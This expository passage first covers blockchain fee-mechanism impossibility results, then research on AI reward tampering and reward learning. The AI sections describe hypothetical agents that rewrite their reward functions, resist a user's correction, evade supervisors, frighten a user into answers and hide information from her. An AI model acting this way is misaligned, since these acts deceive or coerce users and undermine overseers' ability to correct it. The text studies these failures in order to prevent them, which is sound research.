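Ganesh and colleagues call a mechanism off-chain influence proof if the miner can't raise her expected revenue by running any auction outside the protocol. Through such an auction, she can collect payments, tell users what to bid, and decide which bids to include. Users can always ignore it and bid directly.

A second-price auction with encrypted bids is one mechanism that passes. The miner sets a reserve price and forwards the bids without being able to read them. The software decrypts the bids and runs the auction. With the best reserve, this auction earns as much on average as any auction could, so the miner has no reason to run another one elsewhere.

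In an earlier version of this auction, the miner had no official way to set a reserve, so she would have inserted a fake bid to act as one. That version therefore failed the test of miner honesty. Ganesh and colleagues removed the incentive to cheat partly by letting the miner set a reserve under the rules, on the grounds that users should still bid their true values.

The encrypted auction doesn't resist collusion. Suppose there is one place, and the miner colludes with a user who values it at 0.4. One other user has a value between 0 and 1, and the reserve is 0.5. If everyone is honest, the accomplice loses, and the miner sells to the other user for 0.5 half the time, which earns her 0.25 on average. If the accomplice bids 0.7 instead, the other user pays 0.7 with probability 0.3, and otherwise the accomplice gets a place worth 0.4 to him. What he pays the miner stays within the pair, so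 together they expect

$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.49.$$

Ganesh and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. A mechanism that is incentive compatible for users and the miner, off-chain influence proof, and resistant to collusion between the miner and one user can't include anyone, except possibly a user with the highest possible value. The theorem holds even with unlimited block space, encryption and input from the miner.

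In the proof, if truthful bidding is the user's best choice, his chances of inclusion at different bids determine his expected payment up to a constant. If he and the miner can't gain by colluding, truthful bidding must also be best for them as a pair, so the same chances determine the pair's expected net cost (his payment minus her revenue) up to a constant. Her expected revenue is his expected payment minus that net cost, so it can't depend on his bid. It also can't depend on the number of users, because she could otherwise gain by adding a bid of zero, or by colluding with a user who bids zero and leaving him out.

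She can therefore threaten to exclude any user without losing revenue. If a user expects to gain from the mechanism, she can demand half of his average gain as an entry fee. In the example above, the average gain is 0.32, so she would demand 0.16. A user would pay with probability 0.64, so the fee would bring her about 0.10 per user on average. A truthful mechanism can leave her nothing to demand only if it almost never includes users, because otherwise they gain from it.

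### What a protocol has to burn

Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2025), in *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, work out which mechanisms give the miner no reason to run an outside auction. The simplest case is a fixed price $Q$ with unlimited space, where the protocol burns $B$ for each included user and gives the miner the rest. Her expected revenue from including a user equals his expected virtual value $\varphi(v)$, and the burn is her cost. She therefore wants to include exactly those users whose virtual value is at least $B$, and a fixed price does this only if

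$$B = \varphi(Q).$$

For values from 0 to 1, where $\varphi(v) = 2v - 1$, a burn of 0.2 requires a price of 0.6, of which the miner keeps 0.4. Users would pay the same 0.6 under the entry-fee threat. The new mechanism gives the miner what she would have earned from the threat, so she no longer has a reason to make it. Users can be sure that all their bidding can take place inside the protocol, but they don't get a lower price.

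A price can also be too high for the miner. If the protocol charges 0.6 and burns nothing, she earns 0.24 per user. She would rather refund everyone 0.1, which attracts users with values between 0.5 and 0.6 and raises her revenue to 0.25.

The general result treats the miner as a buyer of places for users. Let $v$ be the list of users' values, $X_i(v)$ the probability of including user $i$, and $B(v)$ the total burn. The central condition is that for every other list $w$,

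$$\sum_i \varphi(v_i)X_i(v) - B(v) \;\ge\; \sum_i \varphi(v_i)X_i(w) - B(w).$$

This condition has the same form as the inequality that makes bidders truthful, but the player is the miner, who must not gain by making the protocol act as if users had different values.

Virtual values depend on demand, so a protocol with no demand information of its own needs both encryption and input from the miner. The best reserve price is 0.5 if users' values go up to 1 and 5 if they go up to 10, and the protocol can't determine which applies without the miner's input. Encryption keeps her from reading the bids before she gives that input. If she could see bids of 0.9 and 0.3, she would set the price at 0.9 instead of 0.5.

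When the demand is known, a protocol can work without encryption. If it also uses no randomness, the only mechanisms that give users and the miner no reason to be dishonest and also resist outside auctions are those that charge a fixed price and burn the right amount. These need enough space for everyone willing to pay, so no such mechanism exists for blocks that can fill up. With randomness, some exist for finite blocks if users' values have an upper limit. They give higher bidders a better chance of inclusion. Ganesh and colleagues consider the construction complex and probably impractical.

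They also compare several fixed-price designs, all with unlimited space. Apart from EIP-1559, all of them give the whole price to the miner.

| Who sets the price | Users bid truthfully | Miner follows the rules on-chain | Resists miner–user collusion | Resists outside auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol, which burns it (EIP-1559) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protocol, knowing demand | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
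| Miner, after seeing bids | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Miner, before users bid | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Miner, with encrypted bids | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A miner could commit to a price by publishing it in an earlier block, before users bid. This would make encryption unnecessary, but demand might change before her block arrives.

A protocol could instead estimate demand from past bids, but a miner who plans ahead could corrupt the estimate. Suppose the price is 0.6 and the correct burn is 0.2. Users with values below 0.6 won't be included anyway, so she can pay them a little to bid even less. If their lower bids follow the right pattern, 0.6 looks like the price that a seller with no costs would choose, and the protocol burns nothing. She then keeps 0.6 per included user instead of 0.4. The estimate could also be wrong without manipulation, for example if an announcement on social media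 suddenly raises demand and the miner learns of it before the protocol's estimate reflects it.

### Harm that costs nothing

Incentive compatibility doesn't stop people from harming others when they lose nothing by it. In the second-price auction, Bob can raise his losing bid from 5 to 9 without the miner's help. He still loses and pays nothing, but Alice pays 4 more. To rule this out, Zhang, Park and Wu (2026) propose a further requirement in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, called rational-harm proofness. If a deviation leaves the deviators no worse off than honesty would, it must also leave honest participants no worse off.

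This requirement can't replace incentive compatibility. If honest users bid their full values in a first-price auction, the auction is harm-proof for them because they have no surplus to lose, but they still have an incentive to bid less.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a finite block and a single miner, no mechanism can simultaneously be incentive compatible for users, incentive compatible for the miner, harm-proof against the miner colluding with a user, and profitable for the miner. Any three of these properties are possible together.

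The main step in the proof is an attack that replaces one user's bid with another's. Suppose Alice bids 10 and wins at a price of 2, while Bob bids 5 and gets nothing. The miner drops Alice's bid, and Bob submits a bid of 10 along with a fake bid of 5. The software receives the same two numbers as before, so it confirms the bid of 10 at a price of 2. Bob gains 3, the miner earns the same amount, and Alice loses her place in the block. To prevent this, the mechanism has to include everyone who bids more than a winner's price. Zhang and colleagues construct a sequence of bids for which this would require more places than the block has.

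The attack depends on the miner's power to drop bids, so Zhang and colleagues also consider a committee of at least three miners that runs the auction jointly. A dishonest minority of the committee can add fake bids but can't remove real ones or change the result. The protocol sets a reserve price, chooses winners at random from those who meet it, and charges each winner the reserve. The miners share a fixed payment if there is at least one winner, and the protocol burns the rest. This mechanism is incentive compatible for users and miners, profitable for the miners, and harm-proof against users, miners and coalitions of both. It requires an honest majority, a list of bids that nobody can censor, and a source of randomness that nobody can bias. A dishonest minority couldn't carry out the entry-fee threat because it can't exclude anyone, although Zhang and colleagues don't analyze outside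 auctions.

Some collusion remains profitable. Suppose the reserve is 0.2, three miners share a payment of 0.06, and the only user values inclusion at 0.19. If he bids 0.2, he loses 0.01 and each miner gains 0.02, so a miner who colludes with him can compensate him and still profit. The requirement allows this because no honest participant is worse off.

### Profits from the order of transactions

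These models count only revenue from fees and payments for inclusion, but a miner can also profit from what the transactions do. If a user submits a large order to buy a digital token, the miner can buy some of the token first, let the user's order push up the price, and sell immediately afterward. The user pays more for the tokens, and the miner profits from the price increase. Ganesh and colleagues note that this is profitable even under EIP-1559, where the miner earns nothing from the burned base fee.

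Maryam Bahrani, Pranav Garimidi and Roughgarden studied miners who care which transactions a block contains because the choice affects their profits. Gafni and Yaish summarize this result as showing that no mechanism is incentive compatible for both users and such a miner. The impossibility holds even when nobody colludes or makes threats.

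## A reward function the agent can rewrite

An Ethereum miner can profit from how she fills a block, but she can't rewrite the software that calculates her fees. A learning agent may be able to rewrite the function that calculates its rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer that stores a general-purpose agent's rewards is part of the agent's environment.

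Everitt and colleagues model an agent whose actions can change its own reward function. They ask when changing it is an instrumental goal, meaning an outcome the agent can cause that in turn raises its reward. They also look for agent designs that remove this goal. To do this, they draw a causal diagram and look for paths from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward.

### Causal influence diagrams

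A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. A square node is the agent's decision. A diamond is a utility, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of the utilities. A circle is a chance node, which stands for anything else, such as the weather or a user's mood. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, while a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

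The diagram contains no numbers, so completing the model means specifying how likely each outcome at a node is, given the nodes that point to it. The agent then chooses a policy, which can depend only on the nodes with dotted arrows into its decision.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its choice of posts affects clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not to change her opinions so that she clicks more predictably.

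Suppose that users click on neutral posts 30 percent of the time. Moderate users click on polarizing posts 20 percent of the time, polarized users click on them 50 percent of the time, and seeing many of them polarizes a moderate user. The system gets the most clicks by showing a user polarizing posts, because her click rate rises to 50 percent once she is polarized. To measure how much of this comes from changing her opinions, imagine that the system still shows her polarizing posts but she keeps the opinions she would have had after seeing neutral ones. Her click rate would then be 20 percent instead of 50.

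Because the two rates differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. In symbols, let $X$ be the opinions, $U$ the utility, and $X_d$ the opinions that would result from an alternative decision $d$. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and given what the agent knows,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

A diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect $X$ or $X$ can't affect any utility, so the agent gains nothing by controlling $X$, whatever the probabilities and utility values are.

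A diagram rules out an incentive if it has no suitable path, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. This is because an arrow allows one thing to depend on another without requiring it. If everyone clicked on polarizing posts half the time, the same diagram would still be valid, but holding the user's opinions fixed would change nothing. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that for any diagram with a suitable path, one can choose the numbers it leaves out so that the agent's utility depends entirely on the outcome in question. Other numbers can make the dependence disappear.

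The designers can remove the path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. In the example, the model predicts a click rate of 20 percent for polarizing posts and 30 percent for neutral ones, so the system shows neutral posts. The incentive can return if the model is trained on data from users whom earlier posts had already polarized, because its predictions may not match what the original user would click.

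Diagrams also can't compare the strength of two incentives, and they depend on the modeler knowing what causes what. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues point out that agent designers often know this, because many of the arrows follow directly from their design.

### A model with two reward functions

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one fixed function turns each state into a reward. Everitt and colleagues replace it with two. Let $\Theta_t$ be the implemented reward function at time $t$ and $\Theta_*$ the intended one. In state $S_t$, the observed and intended rewards are

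$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t), \qquad R_t^* = R(S_t;\Theta_*).$$

The implemented function can change at every step, with probabilities $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$, where $A_t$ is the agent's action. These probabilities cover both corrections by the user and edits by the agent.

The modeler then lists the conditions under which the user can expect the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually. Typical conditions are that the agent leaves the function's code alone and doesn't interfere with the feedback that updates the function. The model represents these conditions as a set of acceptable combinations of state and action. The agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. A user's correction also changes the function but isn't tampering.

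### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with a small grid. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and the designer wants it to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two squares in a corner hold the numbers that make up the implemented reward function:

$$R_t = \Theta_t^{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_t^{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

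When the agent steps on one of these squares, the number there flips between −1 and +1. At the start both numbers are wrong, since rocks earn +1 and diamonds −1. A user stands just below the agent's starting square, with a wall to the agent's right. If the agent walks onto the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The conditions on the designer's list are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the number squares.

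Suppose that there are one diamond and two rocks, and that the goal area has room for all three. The agent could follow any of these plans, which give the following rewards per time step once it has finished pushing:

| Plan | Observed reward | Intended reward | Reward under the initial function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then gather the diamond | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Walk around the user, then gather the rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
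| Walk around the user, flip the diamond number, then gather everything | 3 | −1 | 1 |

A standard agent maximizes observed reward, so if it has enough time it chooses the last plan, setting both numbers to +1 and collecting everything. In the diagram, one path from its actions to reward goes through the positions of the objects, as the designer intended, and another goes through the reward function.

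If the implemented reward function already gave the highest possible reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by tampering with it. In other cases, tampering can be strictly better than honest work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that one can add to a decision problem a valuable resource that the agent can reach only by tampering, so that the only optimal policy tampers with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

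The grid also shows why an ordinary Markov decision process is not enough to define tampering. Another designer could build a puzzle game on the same grid, where the corner squares are price switches, the figure below the start is a trap that resets the prices, and the player is supposed to flip a switch before collecting anything. The game has the same states, actions, probabilities and observed rewards as the original task, so it is the same decision process with the same optimal policy. Yet that policy is tampering in the original task and the intended solution in the puzzle. Only $\Theta_*$ and the list of conditions distinguish the two cases, and an ordinary decision process contains neither.

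### Judging the future by the present reward function

A designer could try to protect the reward function with isolation or encryption, as sealed commitments protected bids in the auctions. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such protections to keep working as agents become more capable. They look instead for an objective that gives the agent nothing to gain from tampering.

At time $k$, a standard agent chooses its action to maximize the expected value of the sum on the left below, where $m$ is the last time step. The current-reward-function objective, on the right, changes one subscript:

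$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The agent can raise every later term in the sum on the left by installing a reward function that gives higher rewards. The sum on the right uses only $\Theta_k$, which was already in force when the agent chose its action at time $k$, so the action comes too late to change it.

To use this objective, the agent has to predict the states each plan would lead to and apply its current reward function to those predictions, rather than wait to see what reward arrives. In the grid, flipping the diamond number and gathering everything earns an observed reward of 3. Under the initial function, that plan is worth only 1 because the diamond still counts as −1, so it is worse than gathering only the rocks.

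An earlier version of the idea appears in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), which describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program can replace its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, and credit him with this solution.

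In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an "observation-utility maximizer", which applies a utility function to its observations instead of maximizing an external reward signal. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring discussed equivalent ways of valuing the future that same year. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a reward maximizer works against each of the many ways a designer might try to stop it from tampering, but switching to Dewey's kind of agent removes the problem.

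Bill Hibbard proved a version of the result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent never modifies its utility function, assuming it makes a change only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues removed that assumption in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They proved that if an agent starts with an optimal policy and correctly anticipates the effects of modifying itself, it will adopt only policies that are optimal by its original utility function, however it breaks ties. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

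Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. If the agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then, it expects the command to yield $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, the highest total possible, without winning any games. If it uses its present function instead, it predicts that its later self would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. That would lower its score, so it doesn't enter the command.

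### Planning for a changed reward function, or ignoring it

The new objective specifies how the agent scores future states, but those states also depend on what the agent does later, when it may have a different reward function. In the grid, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call such behavior time-inconsistent and distinguish two kinds of agent by how each deals with it.

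A TI-considering agent plans for changes to its reward function. It works backward from the last time step, determining what it would do at each step under each possible reward function, given its later choices. At the start of the grid, it predicts that if it visits the user, it will then gather the diamond, which scores −1 under its current reward function. Tampering leads to a score of 1, while walking around the user and gathering the rocks leads to 2. The agent therefore gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the number squares.

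This agent scores future states with its present reward function, so it doesn't tamper to get an easier reward, but it does protect a mistaken reward function from correction. In its diagram, a path runs from its present action to the next reward function, then to its next action, and then to the states it scores. The agent can therefore control its later behavior by controlling the next reward function. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally want to preserve their goals for this reason.

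The other kind of agent, called TI-ignoring, chooses each action as if it will follow its current reward function to the end. Everitt and colleagues adapted this idea from work by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that don't resist interruption. When it starts on the grid, the agent expects to gather two rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It takes the direct route to the rocks, which crosses the user's square, and the user corrects the numbers. At the next step the agent plans again with the corrected function and gathers the diamond, as the designer intended.

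This outcome partly depends on where the user stands. The agent is indifferent to correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks. It also doesn't prepare for correction, so it might push a diamond into a corner where nobody can retrieve it just before the user asks for diamonds.

The two kinds of agent have opposite weaknesses. Suppose that the reward function is now correct, but one of the number squares lies on the shortest route to the diamond. An agent that ignores changes would walk over the square and ruin its own reward function, whereas an agent that plans for changes would go around. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it is more important to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. Their 2016 paper had already sorted agents in a similar way, under the names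 in this table:

| Agent | Function used to score the future | Policy expected to choose later actions | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy its easy reward |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Avoids it | Resists correction |

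The hedonistic agent corresponds to the standard agent in the grid, the ignorant one to the agent that ignores changes, and the realistic one to the agent that plans for them. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues assumed that an agent can make any modification at any time. They deliberately overestimated what real agents can do, because an agent that declines every harmful modification when all are available will also decline them when only a few are.

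### Three assumptions

These results need certain arrows to be missing from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues state the requirements as three assumptions about the reward function.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It isn't private if others can read the agent's code and respond to it. Suppose that another robot will push four extra rocks into the goal area for any partner whose code rewards diamonds. The rock-gathering agent scores outcomes by its present reward function. If it ignores how a rewrite would affect its own later actions, it expects a score of 6 from changing the function to reward diamonds and 2 from leaving it unchanged. It therefore has a reason to rewrite the function, even under the new objective. Everitt and colleagues mention the general case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince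 others that it will cooperate.

The reward function must be uninformative, meaning that it doesn't help predict how the world will develop. Suppose a user who wants diamonds will later unlock the left door, and a user who wants rocks will unlock the right one. An agent that plans for changes to its reward function could alter the function and watch how the user repairs it. The agent would then know which door to wait at, so it has a reason to tamper that is unrelated to the reward the altered function would give. An agent that ignores such changes doesn't have this reason, because it plans as if its later self won't see the later reward functions.

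The reward function must also be state-based, meaning that when the agent uses its present function to score a future time, the score may depend on the state of the world at that time but not on which reward function is then in force. A present function that returns whatever the later function returns would be an extreme violation, because it would make the new objective the same as the old one.

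A better-intentioned designer could make a similar mistake by subtracting 10 points whenever the reward function has changed. The penalty would discourage tampering, but also visits to the user. Even the agent that ignores changes to its later behavior would walk around the user to avoid losing points. The 2016 paper advises against such penalties for another reason: they could also block useful changes to the agent's code and aren't needed to prevent harmful ones.

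Under all three assumptions, an agent that plans for changes to its reward function can have only one instrumental goal for that function, which is to preserve it. Preserving it still allows changes that don't affect behavior, such as doubling every reward. For an agent that ignores changes to the function, privacy and the state-based condition alone imply the stronger conclusion that it has no instrumental goal to influence the function.

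Everitt and colleagues accept that these remaining assumptions of the model often won't hold completely. A designer can check them for a particular system. For example, a company that publishes its agent's code knows that the reward function isn't private.

### Problems that the objective doesn't address

An agent that leaves its reward function alone may still have a bad one. If the designer's corrected numbers had rewarded rocks by mistake, both kinds of agent would gather rocks without changing the reward function. The objective also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the function's inputs. The chess agent has no reason to replace its utility function, but it might alter the program that displays the board so that it appears to be winning. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau) models this type of problem separately.

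An agent that plans for changes may also undo parts of its own design. The 2016 paper notes that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score.

An agent can cause harm without having an instrumental goal to do so. Suppose the shortest route to the diamond runs through a flower bed. Trampling the flowers has no effect on reward, so the diagram contains no causal path through the flowers to reward. The agent therefore has no incentive to trample them, yet every optimal policy tramples them. Everitt and colleagues leave such side effects for later work.

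Their results also describe what an ideal agent would do if it maximized a given objective while learning during deployment in the same world that computes its reward. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form to agents that learn from previously collected data, but they don't prove this. They also don't consider whether training produces an agent that pursues the objective.

### Learning algorithms

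Most learning agents adjust estimates of how good each action is, and have no line of code in which a designer could replace $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta_k$. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the related question of how learning algorithms respond when something, such as a supervisor or a damaged motor, overrides the actions they choose.

Suppose a robot can reach a reward of 10 through a corridor where a supervisor permanently stops it half the time, or a reward of 8 by a route without a supervisor. The Q-learning algorithm values an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. In the corridor, the best action is to keep going, so Q-learning values that route at 10 and the robot takes it. Another algorithm, Sarsa, can instead use the value of the action that actually follows. That action is a stop half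 the time, so Sarsa values the corridor at 5 and the robot takes the other route.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning learns the policy that would be optimal if nobody overrode its actions. It therefore has no incentive to evade a supervisor, but it also won't learn to avoid damaging itself. Sarsa does the same if its estimates use the action the policy chose instead of the one that was carried out. Methods that compare whole policies by the total reward they collect, such as evolution strategies, do have an incentive to evade overrides.

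A new reward function also changes what the agent does later. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes in its behavior, while some versions of Sarsa may plan for them. But this difference concerns only the agent's expectations about its later actions. Ordinary Q-learning still learns from whatever reward arrives, so it can learn that flipping a number in the grid brings high reward.

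*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) observed this behavior and tested a remedy based on current-reward-function optimization. One of its tests is a version of rocks and diamonds in which each diamond in the goal area adds 1 to the reward at each step and each rock subtracts 1. A switch changes the observed reward for a rock to +10, although the designer still wants only diamonds. A neural-network form of Q-learning exploited the switch.

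The remedy, called MCVL, treats each new experience as a possible modification of the agent. The agent first trains in a version of the grid without the switch, where it learns a model of the reward and an estimate of long-run value. It then enters the full grid. When it flips the switch, pushes in a rock and receives 10 instead of the −1 it predicted, it proceeds as follows:

1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
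2. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores both with its present reward model and value estimate, which it holds fixed during the comparison.
3. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

The copy that learned about the switch pushes rocks, which the current reward model still scores at −1 each. The agent therefore discards the experience and restarts the episode. The researchers tested MCVL in four grids and three simulated robot tasks, running each ten times. MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary algorithms exploited the flaws.

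The agent needs to look ahead for this method to work. Comparing policies after a single training update didn't reliably prevent exploitation. One update barely changes behavior, and by the time behavior does change, the agent's estimates already favor exploiting the flaw.

The researchers also removed the comparison and trained an agent on a reward model frozen after its initial training, which is close to holding $\Theta_k$ fixed from then on. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed where the frozen model contained errors. In one of the failures, it again cut through a forbidden square when no supervisor was present.

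MCVL's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of its estimates. If every policy's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, accepting an experience lowers the true value of the resulting policy by at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with leaving the experience out. With $\varepsilon = 1$, policies worth 8 and 10 could both score 9, so the agent might accept a loss of 2 but no more. The limit applies to each accepted experience separately.

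The comparison also made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower in the robot tasks. In all but one of the environments, the agent predicted the results of its behavior using the simulation's true rules, which a robot in the real world wouldn't have.

MCVL predicts how learning will change its later behavior and rejects changes that look worse by its current standards, so it is more like the agent that plans for changes than the one that ignores them. It also has that agent's weakness. Without initial training in a safe version of the task, it did no better than ordinary Q-learning. If that training had taught it to value rocks, the same comparison could have led it to discard the experiences that would have corrected the mistake.

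## Learned reward functions and falsified inputs

An agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function has no reason to replace it with one that is easier to satisfy, but the function it started with may be wrong. Designers often can't write down what a user wants, so they have the agent learn it from the user's answers, ratings or corrections while it works. The agent's actions can then affect what it learns. An agent can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself.

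### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who is deciding between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. Banking is the easier career, so a child who wants to be a banker can expect a reward of 10, and one who wants to be a doctor only 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". To get the higher reward, it asks the mother. Because it already knew her answer, it learns nothing by asking and has in effect chosen its own goal.

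Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if no policy changes the reward function that the agent expects to learn on average. It is uninfluenceable, which is a stronger condition, if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent's experience only provides evidence about those facts. In symbols, each possible environment $\mu$ must give each reward function $R$ a fixed probability $P(R \mid \mu)$, and after any complete history $h$ of actions and observations,

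$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

If the parents always agree on a career but the child doesn't know which one, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The child has an even chance of each goal whichever parent it asks, but when the parents disagree, its choice of parent decides the outcome.

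An agent can exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent plays chess as white or black, and it earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that makes it earn the reward when the other side wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses the switch, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

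A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, the child still asks her, because it expects 9 from asking her and only 1 from asking the father. Yet asking her is now worse than asking the father under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way under an unriggable process. They also prove that relabeling the reward functions can turn any riggable process into one where it does.

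An uninfluenceable process can still give the agent the wrong goal. Armstrong and colleagues show that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behavior as some uninfluenceable process defined over a large enough set of environments. That equivalent process may be contrived. In the coin-toss version of the career example, it would have to interpret two recommendations of banking as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The result also implies that some uninfluenceable process would make the chess agent press the switch, so the designer still has to choose which facts determine the reward function.

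### Inferring what the user wants

Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward function $\Theta_*$, which it treats as a hidden fact. Anything the user says or does is evidence about it. If $D$ stands for this evidence, and $S$ and $A$ for the states and actions so far, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\Theta_* \mid D, S, A) \;\propto\; P(\Theta_*)\,P(D \mid \Theta_*, S, A).$$

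The last factor, called the likelihood, is the probability that a user with a given goal would respond in this way.

Suppose the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, and that she names the right one 90 percent of the time. The grid has one diamond and two rocks, and each object is worth 1 if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't. If she says "diamonds", gathering the diamond is worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on average. If she says "rocks", gathering both rocks is worth 1.6. Asking her is worth 1.2 on average, while gathering anything without asking is worth 0 on average, so the agent goes to her first.

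Now suppose the agent could frighten her into saying "rocks". A correct likelihood gives that answer the same probability whatever she wants, so the agent would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to frighten her. But suppose the designer's formula treats every answer as 90 percent reliable, while the agent has learned from experience that threats work. The agent expects to become 90 percent sure that she wants rocks, which is worth 1.6, so it prefers threatening her to asking.

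The agent can't discover this mistake from its data, because it never observes $\Theta_*$ or the intended rewards. Direct learning therefore depends on the likelihood that the designer supplies. One proposal is to derive it from a model of a roughly rational user, who usually takes the actions that serve her goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that this model doesn't cover responses that the agent has corrupted. A bad likelihood can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

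*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a restriction for agents that predict their evidence with one model and interpret it with another. In its example, an agent assigns probability 2/3 to the correct view that losing at chess is worth −1, and 1/3 to the view that it is worth 1. Both views value a neutral position at 0. Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. It expects a value of 1 because it would treat that report as proof that losing is good.

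Under the restriction, the agent may take an action only if its two models give the same probabilities for the reward it will observe. Tampering with the sensor fails this test, because one model predicts a report of 1 with certainty and the other gives it a probability of only 1/3. Losing is then worth $-2/3 + 1/3 = -1/3$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove the general result for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The two models have to agree when there is no tampering. One way to ensure this is to calibrate them in situations that the designer knows to be free of tampering, which makes the method depend on the designer's knowledge of those situations.

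### Questions the user would rather not answer

Everitt and colleagues show that, under direct learning, the agent has only one possible instrumental goal for the user's data, which is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This holds if the data are private, uninformative about how the world will develop, and kept out of the reward calculation, conditions similar to those for the current-reward-function objective.

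That still gives the agent a reason to interrogate the user by force. If pressure makes her answers more informative, it serves the one goal the guarantee allows. Her distress counts against the plan only to the extent that the agent already thinks the intended reward function penalizes it. Uninfluenceability doesn't rule out coercion either, because it prevents the agent from steering which reward function it learns but doesn't limit how the agent speeds up its learning.

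A helpful agent may also have reasons to keep information from the user. Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether the user prefers tea or coffee, and today the coffee is stale. If she knows the coffee is stale, she will choose tea whatever her usual taste. If the assistant hides this, she may get one bad cup, but her choice shows the assistant which drink to make for the rest of the year. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an assistant that shares the user's goals may need to interfere with her observations if she chooses only by immediate results. This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences, or if she plays optimally, taking into account what her choices teach it.

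### What the user would have said

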